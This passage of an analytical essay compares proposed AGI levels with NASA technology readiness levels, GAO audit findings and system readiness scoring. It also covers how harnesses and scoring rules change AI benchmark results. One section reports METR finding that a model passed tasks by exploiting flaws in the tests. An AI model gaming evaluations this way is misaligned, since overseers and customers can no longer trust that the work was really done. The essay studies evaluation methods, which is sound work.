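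The most consequential gap is the share of tasks that a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, and they decline to set a number. Suppose a system performs at Expert level or better on 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, at Competent level or better on 85, and at Emerging level or better on all of them. The system is an Expert AGI if a simple majority is enough, a Competent AGI if it must pass 80% of the tasks, and only an Emerging AGI if it must pass 90%.

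Morris and colleagues also suggest that a critic can show that a system has not reached a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. This fits poorly with a pass mark below 100%, since a system could fail those tasks and still pass enough of the others. Limiting which failures count would fix the problem but would require an agreed list of tasks.

Such a list could never be complete, so Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding. That would make it harder for developers to prepare a system for known questions. But two systems with the same level would have passed different tests, unless testers re-examined the older one. JPL had an easier job in this respect because its system had to do one thing, and the 60-metre requirement did not change as the technology improved.

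### Potential and deployment

Under their principle of "Potential, not Deployment", Morris and colleagues accept a demonstration of ability without requiring release, partly because release faces legal and social obstacles. If AGI meant a system that had taken over a certain amount of human work, nobody could identify one until companies had adopted it. Releasing a very capable system just to measure it could also be dangerous or unethical.

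These are good reasons not to make TRL 9 a condition of AGI, but much weaker reasons to stop at laboratory tests, because NASA's ladder has several levels in between. A system at TRL 8 has not yet flown a mission. NASA's examples are the Cassini and Galileo probes after qualification but before launch. The Xombie flights tested navigation in a realistic descent without risking a rover. An AI developer could similarly test an accounting agent on a month of a company's old records, with missing receipts and contradictory instructions, without sending anything to the tax office. The developer would learn how the agent copes with real work without having to put it on sale.

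Safety is a stronger argument when the abilities being tested are dangerous. Morris and colleagues lean towards testing for skills such as deception and advanced biochemistry in a sandbox that isolates the system from the outside world. But this is a reason to choose the test environment carefully, as NASA's engineers do when they simulate launch vibration or extreme cold on the ground. It is hard to make the sandbox realistic enough for the result to hold outside it.

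Rating AI systems by their potential has one clear advantage when the ratings serve as warnings. A mission manager uses a TRL to decide whether to rely on a technology, so an inflated rating may lead to the loss of a spacecraft. A government that uses AGI levels as warnings has more to fear from a rating that is too low, because a system might do serious harm before it has any record of use. It would therefore be a mistake for the government to withhold a high level until it had evidence from use.

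Every demonstration takes place under some conditions, and a capability claim that omits them is incomplete. Morris and colleagues partly accept this. They express doubts about DALL-E 2 in ordinary use, and they want tests to approximate deployed rather than idealised performance. Testers who followed this principle would need something close to the "relevant environment" of technology readiness levels, and a high score on tidy, self-contained questions would not be enough for a general level.

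### How conditions change the result

Scoring rules are among the conditions of a test, and they can greatly change its result. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a system completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating, which means passing a task by exploiting a flaw in the test.

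A tester can count a run with cheating as a failure, leave it out or accept the pass. Counting it as a failure gives the lowest figure and is closest to the experience of a customer, who wants the work done. Leaving it out inflates the result if the system cheats mainly on tasks it can't do honestly, because those failures are no longer counted, though this may look like a fairer measure of potential. Accepting the pass measures how well the system satisfies the scoring program, which is a different ability from doing the work.

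METR had also warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and only the lowest of the three figures is within that range. None of them would be a finished result by NASA's criterion. If a prototype passed a test by an unforeseen route, an engineer would conclude that the prediction had failed and would repair the test before assigning a level.

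Where a test takes place can matter as much as how it is scored. A common worry is that AI could enable untrained people to do dangerous laboratory work. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial that tested 153 beginners in an actual laboratory. Of those who had help from mid-2025 AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without AI help.

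If the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to four people in one and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out that AI help doubled the completion rate, or halved it. It did not show the large benefit that someone might have predicted from a model's answers to written biology questions. A written test examines only the model, whereas a beginner in the trial had to ask a useful question, recognise a poor answer and carry out the step by hand.

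The test should include novices because the worry is about what they can do with AI. This holds even if, as a defender of potential could argue, the models may have had the necessary knowledge and the novices failed to draw it out. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025. NASA would not give a new design the rating of its predecessor, and by the same reasoning newer models need a new trial, whether one expects reassuring or alarming results.

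### A laboratory protocol for AGI

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed cognitive profiles and a three-stage procedure for producing them. The 2023 levels had no such procedure.

Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties. Each task should isolate one faculty, so that a low score points to a specific weakness. The tasks should be held out, or kept private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training. They should also vary in difficulty and format, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write its own answers to the same problems.

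Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks as the AI system under the same conditions, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. This partly answers the question about tools that Morris and colleagues left open. If an AI system may search the internet during a history test, the people may too, although Burnell and colleagues point out that the test then no longer measures memory.

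Finally, the testers build the profile. They can score each faculty by adding up the task results or by using a statistical model that estimates the underlying ability. Either way, Burnell and colleagues want them to report the uncertainty, some of which comes from tasks that are badly designed or fail to isolate the intended faculty. AI systems can also give very different answers when they repeat the same task, especially if it has many steps.

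Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient, partly because many are public and partly because they leave large gaps. To help fill these gaps, they announced a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These five abilities make up half of any cognitive profile, and the evidence for them will remain weak until good tests exist.

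In NASA's terms, the protocol provides a well-controlled laboratory test. It specifies the procedure, the comparison group and the treatment of error, and it guards against leaked answers. But it leaves out most conditions of real use, because a task that isolates attention can't also include an impatient customer, a broken spreadsheet and a change of plan. This is acceptable in a laboratory test, which is also where space technology begins.

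Burnell and colleagues leave the later steps to other evaluations. They insist that cognitive tests do not replace end-to-end tests, in which a system does the actual tasks of the setting where it will be used. They would also separately measure a system's speed and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do, such as how readily it takes risks. A TRL-style assessment of an AI system would have to cover all of this from level 5 onwards.

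Neither kind of evaluation yet provides the prediction that would connect the two. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties to perform well in many real-world contexts, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to practical work. JPL could use measurements taken at short range to calculate what to expect during a landing on Mars, but nobody can calculate how many invoices a system will misfile in a month from the fact that it outperforms 80% of people on memory and 40% on attention. A developer could count the misfiled invoices during a trial in one office, but without a prediction to check the count against, they would have little reason to expect the same result in the next office.

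## Where technology readiness assessments have failed

Programme managers expect less trouble from a technology at TRL 7 than from one at TRL 3, and the available evidence supports that expectation. Even so, programmes with large budgets have repeatedly gone ahead with technologies that were below the required level or had never been rated.

### Evidence that readiness matters

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. For GAO's *Best Practices* (1999), its auditors studied 23 technologies, 19 from five weapon programmes and four from commercial products. They asked managers what TRL each technology had reached when it joined a product's design. The answers ranged from 2 to 9. The auditors could compare these levels with later costs and delays for four products:

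| Product | Key technologies and their TRLs at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | Five, at TRL 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition | Five, at TRL 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | One, at TRL 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car | Two, at TRL 8 | None | None |

The submunition was supposed to find tanks by their noise. The Army launched the programme knowing little about whether that was feasible.

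Four products are a small sample, and the two failures were military while the two successes were commercial. The managers also assigned the levels in retrospect, when many already knew how their projects had turned out. GAO acknowledged that changes in scope and funding had contributed to Comanche's problems. It also cited two weapon programmes that had started with more mature technologies and were still within 15% of their estimates. One, an amphibious vehicle for the Marines, later ran into serious cost and reliability problems, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2011.

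Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, had a larger sample of 28 NASA programmes. They measured slippage as the extra time a programme took, divided by the original estimate, so a four-year programme that takes six years has slipped by 50%. Average slippage fell at every level:

| TRL at the start | Average slippage |
|---|---|
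| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 19% |
| 8 | 7% |

They fitted the curve slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL) to these averages, which means each additional level cuts the expected slippage by about 43%. The curve fits well (R² = 0.94), but it is fitted to only five averages, each from about six programmes. Individual programmes varied much more. At every level, even TRL 4, at least one finished almost exactly on time, while the fitted worst case at TRL 4 is a slippage of about 210%. Programmes that start with immature technology may also be more ambitious in other ways, so readiness may not account for the whole difference.

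Dubos and colleagues gave each programme a single TRL by averaging its components' levels, weighted by cost, and rounding down. Suppose a spacecraft spends 90% of its budget on components at TRL 8 and 10% on one at TRL 3. Its average is 7.5, so it counts as TRL 7, even if it can't fly without the immature component. Dubos and colleagues assumed that inexpensive components rarely delay a schedule, which is plausible on average but may not hold for this spacecraft.

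GAO found that weapon programmes accepted immature technology, despite its cost, mainly because of how the Pentagon distributed money. Its research organisations usually had no funds to take a technology past TRL 5, whereas weapon programmes had large budgets. A technology therefore often had to join a programme before it was ready, in order to get the money to mature. Competition for funds also rewarded programmes that promised unique features. At most of the leading companies GAO studied, managers waited until a technology reached TRL 8, and they could still refuse it then. Jaguar's team turned down a night vision system at TRL 8 because it cost too much.

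### Leaving a technology off the list

The US Navy plans to buy 12 Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. In 2017 it expected to spend $128 billion developing and buying them. Before such a programme formally begins, the Department of Defense has to certify to Congress that engineers have demonstrated the programme's technologies in a relevant environment (TRL 6). But assessors rate only the technologies they consider critical, so an immature technology can go unrated if they leave it off the list.

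The Navy's 2015 assessment of the Columbia-class submarine listed two critical technologies: a device for removing carbon dioxide from the air and a system in the stern whose details are secret. GAO's *Columbia Class Submarine* (2017) identified four more: the electric drive, the nuclear reactor, the missile compartment, and the propulsor (which pushes the submarine through the water) and related parts of the stern. None of the four had reached TRL 7, GAO's standard for a mature technology.

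The Navy's reasons for the omissions had little to do with maturity. Its assessors agreed that the electric drive was unproven and that the submarine depended on it, but they left it out because they did not consider it a "technology development effort", a term they never defined. They left out the reactor because another office was responsible for it, and they did not assess the missile compartment either.

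The Department of Defense replied that GAO's criteria would make nearly every system on a submarine critical. It also cited a policy memo that told assessors to rate technology maturity and ignore engineering and integration risk. The first objection has some force, because a list of nearly every system would not show anyone where to look. But the Navy had already treated three of the four omitted technologies as key technical efforts in its documents, which included plans for managing their risks. Its engineers therefore knew about risks that the assessment did not report to Congress. The Navy was due to request another $8.7 billion before it next had to report on the technologies, but Congress closed that gap with new reporting requirements in December 2017.

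According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the programme estimates that the first submarine is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. The omissions may not have caused the delay. The Navy had allowed seven years for construction, less than it had needed for any recent first-of-class submarine, so this one might have been late even with mature technology.

An assessor may also have no list of critical technologies to rate. The Army put its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle on a fast development track in 2018 but did not identify the vehicle's critical technologies until about seven years later, and several turned out to be immature. GAO counted 11 programmes that had started on this track since 2018 without identifying any critical technologies. A programme that lists no critical technologies has no low ratings to explain, so it may look safer than one that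 has listed its immature ones.

### Testing something easier than the finished system

The Navy tested the electric drive of its Zumwalt-class destroyer on land, but with only half of the ship's power generation and propulsion equipment. According to GAO, the Navy discovered performance problems only when it ran the system at full power on the ship, well after installation. The land test used real equipment but did not reproduce the conditions that exposed these problems.

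The Navy planned to avoid this mistake on the Columbia class by testing a full-size drive at full power on land. But in February 2017 it found a manufacturing defect in the first full-size motor, and the repair was expected to take up to nine months. To recover some of the lost time, the Navy decided to start the tests with a smaller motor. The decision was sensible, but it shows how a delay can make a test less realistic without anyone changing the definition of a level.

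The definitions also leave some room for generous ratings. The Department of Defense accepts tests in a "high-fidelity laboratory environment" for TRL 6. Assessors have to decide how realistic a laboratory must be to qualify, and those under pressure to approve a programme have a reason to be lenient.

Stricter rules can be impractical, as the Department pointed out when it objected to GAO's preference for TRL 7. For example, nobody can test a submarine's propulsion at sea until the submarine is built. GAO accepted that a land test could be enough if the prototype was close to the final design.

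The propulsor did not meet that condition. The Department rated it at TRL 9 because Virginia-class submarines already used the technology. But the Columbia version had to differ in size, weight and rotation speed, and its design was unfinished. GAO rejected the rating for much the same reason that NASA lowers the TRL of reused equipment when its design and operating environment change.

### Going ahead without the required level

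An accurate assessment may also not change the decision. The Navy rated Columbia's secret stern system at TRL 4, two levels below the requirement, and received a waiver. One of the system's components had no backup, so if it failed, the submarine would lose the capability it provided.

A waiver can be reasonable. The first Columbia submarine must begin patrols in fiscal year 2031 because the older submarines are wearing out, and waiting for every technology to mature might have left too few at sea. GAO accepted that a programme may take such a risk, but thought it should then set aside enough time and money to deal with problems. It found that the Columbia programme had not done so.

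The Army's Future Combat Systems programme took the same risk on a much larger scale. It was meant to equip brigades with new armoured vehicles, drones and sensors linked by a network. The Army began full development in 2003, when most of the critical technologies were immature, and expected them to mature during development. In 2008 GAO reported that only two of the 44 critical technologies had reached the level it would have wanted at the start. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009, after the Army had spent close to $20 billion. Immature technology was only part of the reason. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, also thought the vehicles' design did not reflect the lessons of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

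The Navy made a similar decision with the aircraft carrier USS *Gerald R. Ford*, but that program survived. Construction began while engineers were still developing the ship's electromagnetic catapults, the gear that stops landing aircraft, and the elevators that carry weapons to the flight deck. Part of the stopping gear failed in land tests, and engineers had to redesign it during construction. The Navy accepted the ship in 2017 at a cost of about $13 billion, more than $2 billion over the original estimate. The ship did not have all 11 elevators working until the end of 2021.

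### Mistaking readiness for remaining work

The James Webb Space Telescope passed its technology review but still exceeded its budget and schedule. By January 2007 its critical technologies, including its mirrors and infrared detectors, had reached TRL 6. About two years later NASA committed to a cost of roughly $5 billion and a launch in 2014. The telescope launched in December 2021, and its total cost was close to $10 billion.

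There is no sign that the ratings were wrong, and the telescope has worked very well in space. An independent panel concluded in 2010 that the main problems were in budgeting and management, since the budget had left out known work and held too little in reserve. The telescope was delayed later when technicians damaged valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent, and when fasteners came loose from the sunshield cover during a test.

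A manager cannot tell from a TRL 6 rating how many hours of work are left, how many parts workers will damage, or how hard it will be to make the parts work together. The steps also differ greatly in length. Terrain relative navigation took 15 years to get from TRL 1 to TRL 2, then one year to reach TRL 3.

A manager can still use a TRL to plan, using records from earlier programmes. Dubos and colleagues calculated how much time a programme should add to its estimate for a given chance of finishing on schedule. At TRL 6, adding 30% gives an even chance, and adding 43% gives an 80% chance. These figures assume slippage follows a bell curve, because 28 programmes were too few to show its true shape. They are rough, but much better than treating TRL 6 as two-thirds of the way to TRL 9.

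### Complaints from practitioners and the official response

Engineers who use TRLs recognise many of these problems. Alison Olechowski and colleagues interviewed people at seven organisations and identified 15 difficulties, which they grouped under system complexity, planning and review, and assessment validity. Practitioners complained that ratings were subjective and the scale imprecise. They also had trouble with waivers and with judging how much effort the next level would take. Because the study looked for problems, it can't show how often each one occurs.

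GAO responded with a guide to technology readiness assessments, which it first issued in 2016 and updated in 2020. Under the guide, a technology is critical if it is new and the system needs it to meet requirements, or if it poses a major risk to cost, schedule or performance. A proven technology can become critical again when engineers use it in a different form or for a different function. These rules would have required assessors to include Columbia's electric drive. GAO relaxes its TRL 7 standard to TRL 6 for satellites, which are hard to test in space.

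The guide does not bind the Department of Defense, which prefers another standard and has long rejected TRL 7 as a condition for starting development. The Department's fast track, which is supposed to deliver a prototype or a usable system within five years, has no clear requirement for mature technology. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies, some at TRL 3 or 4. The F-15EX fighter, whose critical technologies were at TRL 7 or higher, reached full-rate production within five years. Its success is easy to explain because it is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972. In July 2026 GAO recommended that programmes on the fast track either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Department agreed.

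### How an AGI level claim could fail

Omission is the greatest danger for an AGI level, because Morris and colleagues leave the list of tasks open. Suppose a system must pass 90% of 100 tasks and passes 88. If the developer removes three of the failed tasks because they are badly written or not really cognitive, the system has passed 88 out of 97, or nearly 91%, and reaches the level. Some tasks really are badly written, so an outsider could not assume that the developer had cheated. The developer could reduce the doubt by fixing the list before the test and publishing every later removal and the reason for it. Even then, an AGI claim would be harder to check than the submarine program was for GAO's auditors, who knew that a submarine needs a reactor and could see that it was missing from the list. There is no agreed parts list for general intelligence, though the ten faculties that Burnell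 and colleagues propose are a start.

A developer could also repeat the Zumwalt mistake by testing a multi-day agent, OpenAI's level 3, only on one-hour jobs. The developer could then miss errors that build up slowly, and customers would find them instead. For example, a wrong assumption on Monday could spoil everything the agent does by Thursday.

Waivers matter less for now, since neither the Google DeepMind levels nor OpenAI's five levels require anyone to hold back a system that falls short. That could change if a law or contract attached consequences to a level. Developers might then push ratings down as well as up. A weapon programme nearly always benefits from a higher TRL, but an AI developer might prefer a lower level if a higher one brought expensive safety duties. It would then have a reason to leave the tasks its system does best out of the assessment.

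People can misread an AGI level as a measure of remaining work even when the developer has been honest. A company at level 2 of 5 is not 40% of the way to the top, and moving from the 50th to the 90th percentile of skilled adults could take a few months or many years. Nobody has records for AGI like those of the 28 NASA programmes, so forecasting from a system's level is mostly guesswork.

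## When every part is ready but the system is not

A TRL rates one technology, but a finished system contains many. Two devices can each have flown for years and still fail together because one sends data in a format the other can't read, or gives off more heat than the other can tolerate. Neither device's TRL would reflect this problem, because neither rating covers how the devices interact.

Popovich (2025), a spacecraft engineer at Northrop Grumman, writes in *The TRA Tool* that buyers of major systems often require every component to be at TRL 6 by the preliminary design review, and that technologies at TRL 6 or above generally escape scrutiny. A team could therefore pass the review without having joined any two components together.

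### Rating the connections

Sauser, Verma and colleagues (2006), in *From TRL to SRL*, proposed a system readiness level (SRL), which combines TRLs with a second scale, the integration readiness level (IRL). An IRL rates the connection between two technologies. The early definitions drew on a model of how computer networks exchange data, which suits a data link better than a bolt or a cooling pipe. Later versions follow the wording of TRLs more closely:

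| IRL | State of the connection |
|---|---|
| 0 | No integration |
| 1 | Engineers have identified the interface |
| 2 | They have specified to some extent how the parts affect each other |
| 3 | The parts are compatible, down to the details of the interface |
| 4 | The parts work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | They work together in a relevant environment |
| 6 | They work together end to end in a relevant environment |
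| 7 | A prototype of the whole works in a realistic operational environment |
| 8 | The finished integration has passed its qualification tests |
| 9 | The integration has worked in successful missions |

Popovich doubts that one number can describe an interface that is mechanical, electrical and thermal at once. If the bolts fit but the data link drops out, an assessor has to decide whether to rate the bolts or the link.

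### Calculating a system's score

Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez, in *System Maturity Indices for Decision Support in the Defense Acquisition Process*, explain the calculation in steps:

1. Divide every TRL and every IRL by 9, so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. Put the IRLs in a matrix with a row and a column for each part. A part's connection with itself counts as 1, and two parts with no connection get 0.
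3. Multiply the matrix by the list of TRLs. This gives each part a sum of TRLs, its own and those of the parts it connects to, each weighted by the quality of the connection.
4. Divide each part's sum by the number of its connections, including the one with itself.
5. Average the results.

For part *i* with *n* connections, steps 1 to 4 amount to:

SRLᵢ = (1/nᵢ) × Σⱼ (IRLᵢⱼ/9) × (TRLⱼ/9)

Suppose a camera and a computer are both at TRL 9, and engineers have settled every detail of the interface but have never run the two together, so the connection is at IRL 3. Both scaled TRLs are 1, and the scaled IRL is 0.33. The camera's sum is 1 for itself plus 0.33 × 1 for the computer, which is 1.33. Half of that is 0.67. The computer's result is the same, so the system's SRL is also 0.67.

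Now suppose the camera is at TRL 9, the computer is at TRL 5, and the connection between them is at IRL 9. This combination is somewhat artificial, since a connection can hardly be proven in missions before both parts have flown, but an assessor might defend it if the connector is a standard one with a long record. The camera's sum is 1 + 1 × 0.56, or 1.56, and half of that is 0.78. The computer also scores 0.78, even though it is the only part that needs work.

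The formula ranks the system with the immature computer higher. The two calculations differ in only one value, 0.33 versus 0.56, so the ranking depends on treating IRL 3 as less mature than TRL 5. But IRL and TRL are different scales, and their definitions include no way to convert between them.

Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez wanted managers to use the score to place a system in the Pentagon's acquisition process, but their presentation contains two sets of thresholds. Both place a score of 0.67 in the development and demonstration phase. The first set also places 0.78 there, but the second places it in operations and support, when the customer is already using the system. The second set would therefore treat a system as ready for service while its computer is still a test model.

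Popovich also remarks that the written definitions of system levels, which run from 1 to 9, don't always match the arithmetic. The two examples support this, at least if we multiply a score by nine to get its level. The camera and computer that nobody has run together come out at level 6, which means that engineers have validated that the components can be integrated. But the pair is only at IRL 3, which means that engineers haven't yet tried integrating them in a laboratory.

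Still, the formula can reveal a problem that a list of TRLs would miss. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez applied it to a proposed robotic mission to service the Hubble Space Telescope. The six technologies they rated, including a robot arm and a laser sensor, were at TRL 6 to 8, so each would have met a TRL 6 requirement. But at least one connection was only at IRL 2, and the system scored 0.48, which put it in the technology development phase. NASA never flew the robotic mission and sent astronauts in 2009 instead, so the score could not be checked against the robotic mission's results.

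### Only as ready as the weakest part

A simpler rule is to give the system the level of its least mature part. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, adopt this rule in their version of the scale for machine learning, where the parts may be models, data pipelines or other software. It gives the two systems above levels 9 and 5, the reverse of the SRL's ranking:

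| Method | Two parts at TRL 9, joined at IRL 3 | Parts at TRL 9 and 5, joined at IRL 9 |
|---|---|---|
| SRL | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Lowest TRL | 9 | 5 |
| Lowest TRL, lowest IRL | 9, 3 | 5, 9 |

The weakest-part rule gives a low rating to the system with the immature computer, and it would do the same for the spacecraft that averaged TRL 7 despite one immature component. But it gives the top rating to a system whose camera and computer are each fully mature, even if nobody has tested them together, unless the assessor rates the connection between them as a separate part.

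Popovich considers both the lowest TRL and the average TRL too simple for a complex system. If the lowest TRL sets the level, a spacecraft with one part at TRL 5 gets the same level as a spacecraft with fifty such parts, though the first needs far less work. This rule also doesn't account for whether the weak part has a backup. But it is useful as a warning, because adding good parts can't offset a bad one.

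The last row of the table comes from *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index* (Kujawski, 2010), a fierce critique by an engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School. He proposed reporting the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL as a pair, without combining them. The pair (9, 3) is neither better nor worse than (5, 9), but a manager can tell from each where the problem is. He also suggested a plain table showing how many technologies and connections are at each level. He admitted that neither method estimates the cost or time needed to finish the system.

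### The trouble with averaging ranks

Kujawski's main objection to the SRL is mathematical. TRLs and IRLs are ordinal, meaning their numbers rank the levels but do not measure the distances between them. Such numbers can be compared to find which is higher or lowest, but it makes no sense to add, multiply or average them.

Averaging TRLs can rank two systems differently depending on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one system has parts at TRL 4 and 9, with an average of 6.5, and a second has two parts at TRL 7, with an average of 7. If someone decides that proof in actual missions is worth more and relabels level 9 as 12, the levels stay in the same order, but the first system now averages 8 and ranks higher. The definitions don't specify whether the top level should count as 9 or 12, so they don't determine which system is more mature. The weakest-part rule ranks the second system higher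 under either labelling.

In *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, Conrow estimated the distances between technology readiness levels with the analytic hierarchy process, which derives numerical values from people's judgements of pairs of items. The resulting values differed from the ranks 1 to 9 by 166% on average. The exact figure depends on the method, which has critics, but a discrepancy this large makes it hard to defend the ranks as a good enough approximation.

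Kujawski also found odd behaviour in an example that Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez had used to explain their formula. Its three parts are at TRL 9, 6 and 6. The connection between parts 1 and 2 is at IRL 1, the one between parts 2 and 3 is at IRL 7, and parts 1 and 3 are not connected. The SRL is 0.52. When Kujawski added a perfect connection between parts 1 and 3, the score of part 3 rose from 0.59 to 0.73, above its own scaled TRL of 0.67, because the formula now counted part 1's higher TRL towards it.

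The SRL also rises, from 0.52 to 0.73, if an assessor leaves the poor connection between parts 1 and 2 off the diagram, because the formula no longer counts it. The same omission would improve Kujawski's pair from (6, 1) to (6, 7), so his method doesn't protect against an incomplete list of connections either.

Kujawski illustrated the danger of averages with an example from *The Big Short*, Michael Lewis's book about the 2008 financial crisis. Borrowers who all have a credit score of 615 are much safer to lend to than a group in which half score 550 and half 680, though both groups have the same average. An average can similarly hide an essential part of a system that doesn't work.

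Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, went further and called the matrix operations "meaningless". McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013) looked for better mathematics in *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels*, deriving four properties an SRL ought to have and discussing tropical algebra as well as ordinary matrix algebra. In one form of tropical algebra, taking the minimum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication. This stops strong parts from making up for weak ones in a total, but it still adds a TRL to an IRL as though they had a common unit.

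### What the defenders say

The SRL's developers replied that people often calculate with ranks. Universities average grades, and safety engineers multiply ranks for the severity and likelihood of a failure. Kujawski answered that grade averages are designed to let a good mark make up for a bad one, but high scores elsewhere shouldn't make up for a critical technology that isn't ready. He also cited research showing that the safety engineers' method ranks risks inconsistently. The popularity of such calculations helps to explain why managers accept the SRL, but it doesn't make the resulting numbers more meaningful.

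A more promising defence is to limit how the score is used. Its developers have said that one system's SRL is not comparable with another's, so a manager should use it only to follow the same system over time. That avoids some of the worst comparisons, such as the one between the camera-and-computer systems. But thresholds for acquisition phases reintroduce comparisons, because they apply the same cut-offs to every system. Even for a single system, the score could rise through easy progress on one part while an essential connection stayed at IRL 1.

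Sauser (2012), in *System Maturity and Architecture Assessment Methods, Processes, and Tools*, argued that systems engineers have little hard data and often have to rely on measures based on judgement, which they can do if they understand the limits. He reported that trials with Army and Navy organisations, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman had shown the method to be useful, though it had not made assessments less subjective. In an email that Kujawski reproduced, Sauser wrote that the SRL was working well for all his customers and offered to put Kujawski in touch with them, but Kujawski says he never received the contact details.

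Satisfied users are some evidence that the exercise helps. Sauser's *System Readiness Level* reports that programmes tend to underrate integration and so overestimate their maturity, and that the rating process leads to insightful discussions within a team. These benefits are plausible, but they come from rating the connections and arguing about the results, so a team could get them without the multiplication.

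### A model, an agent or a product

AI developers face the same difficulty, but it is less clearly defined because people use one name for the model, the agent and the product. The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. An agent is a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A product may add filters, a user interface and other models. A developer who announces a level for "the AI" could mean any of the three.

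Burnell and colleagues recommend rating the system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They expect isolating the model to become increasingly impractical, since developers often don't disclose how their systems work and the components may be hard to separate. Testing the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the system performs in use. They point out that the human brain is modular too, with distinct but connected systems.

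They admit the serious drawback that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the harness around it. They compare this to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator. The comparison is apt for a developer who wants to know whether a new model is better than the old one. The drawback matters less to an accountancy firm choosing between two systems, since the firm will use the harness too.

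Burnell and colleagues do not combine their ten faculty scores, so a high average can't hide a weakness. A system at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 10th on memory would average about the 90th, which sounds like an expert. They would say that it has a significant weakness and probably can't do some real tasks that most people can. This is close to the weakest-part rule, but the weakest part is harder to identify in AI. A developer might largely remove the memory weakness by connecting the system to an external store of notes, without changing the model.

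### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A clear example came in September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs AI benchmarks, had tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two headline scores, published on the same day: 62.7% with what it calls the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

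The games and the model were the same, but the two setups let the model retain different amounts from one move to the next. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, these features preserved its private reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations to fit in its working memory.

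The headline figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but this makes little difference to the gap:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at the lowest setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run rather than average several, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance, but the gap between the columns is far too large and consistent to be explained that way.

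OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

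ARC Prize uses the Standard figure to compare companies because every model works under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows how easily people ignore this. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%, which is the proper figure to compare with Sol's and is still a large improvement.

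It is less clear which figure better describes what Astra can do. People don't forget their reasoning after each move, so the Provider Adapter arguably makes the comparison with them fairer. ARC Prize counters that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which provides all the information it needs and lets it keep any notes it writes. In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run its own code. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no such help.

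ARC Prize also had good reason to be wary of harnesses. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% came from the people who built the harness. The Provider Adapter is different because its features are general, and Astra succeeded with it on games that ARC Prize does not publish.

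TNW objects that the 99.9% figure is for an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. This is only partly right, since OpenAI says it uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. For customers of those products, the Provider Adapter figure may well be the closer match. A company that buys access to the model and builds its own harness could get results nearer the Standard figure, or below it.

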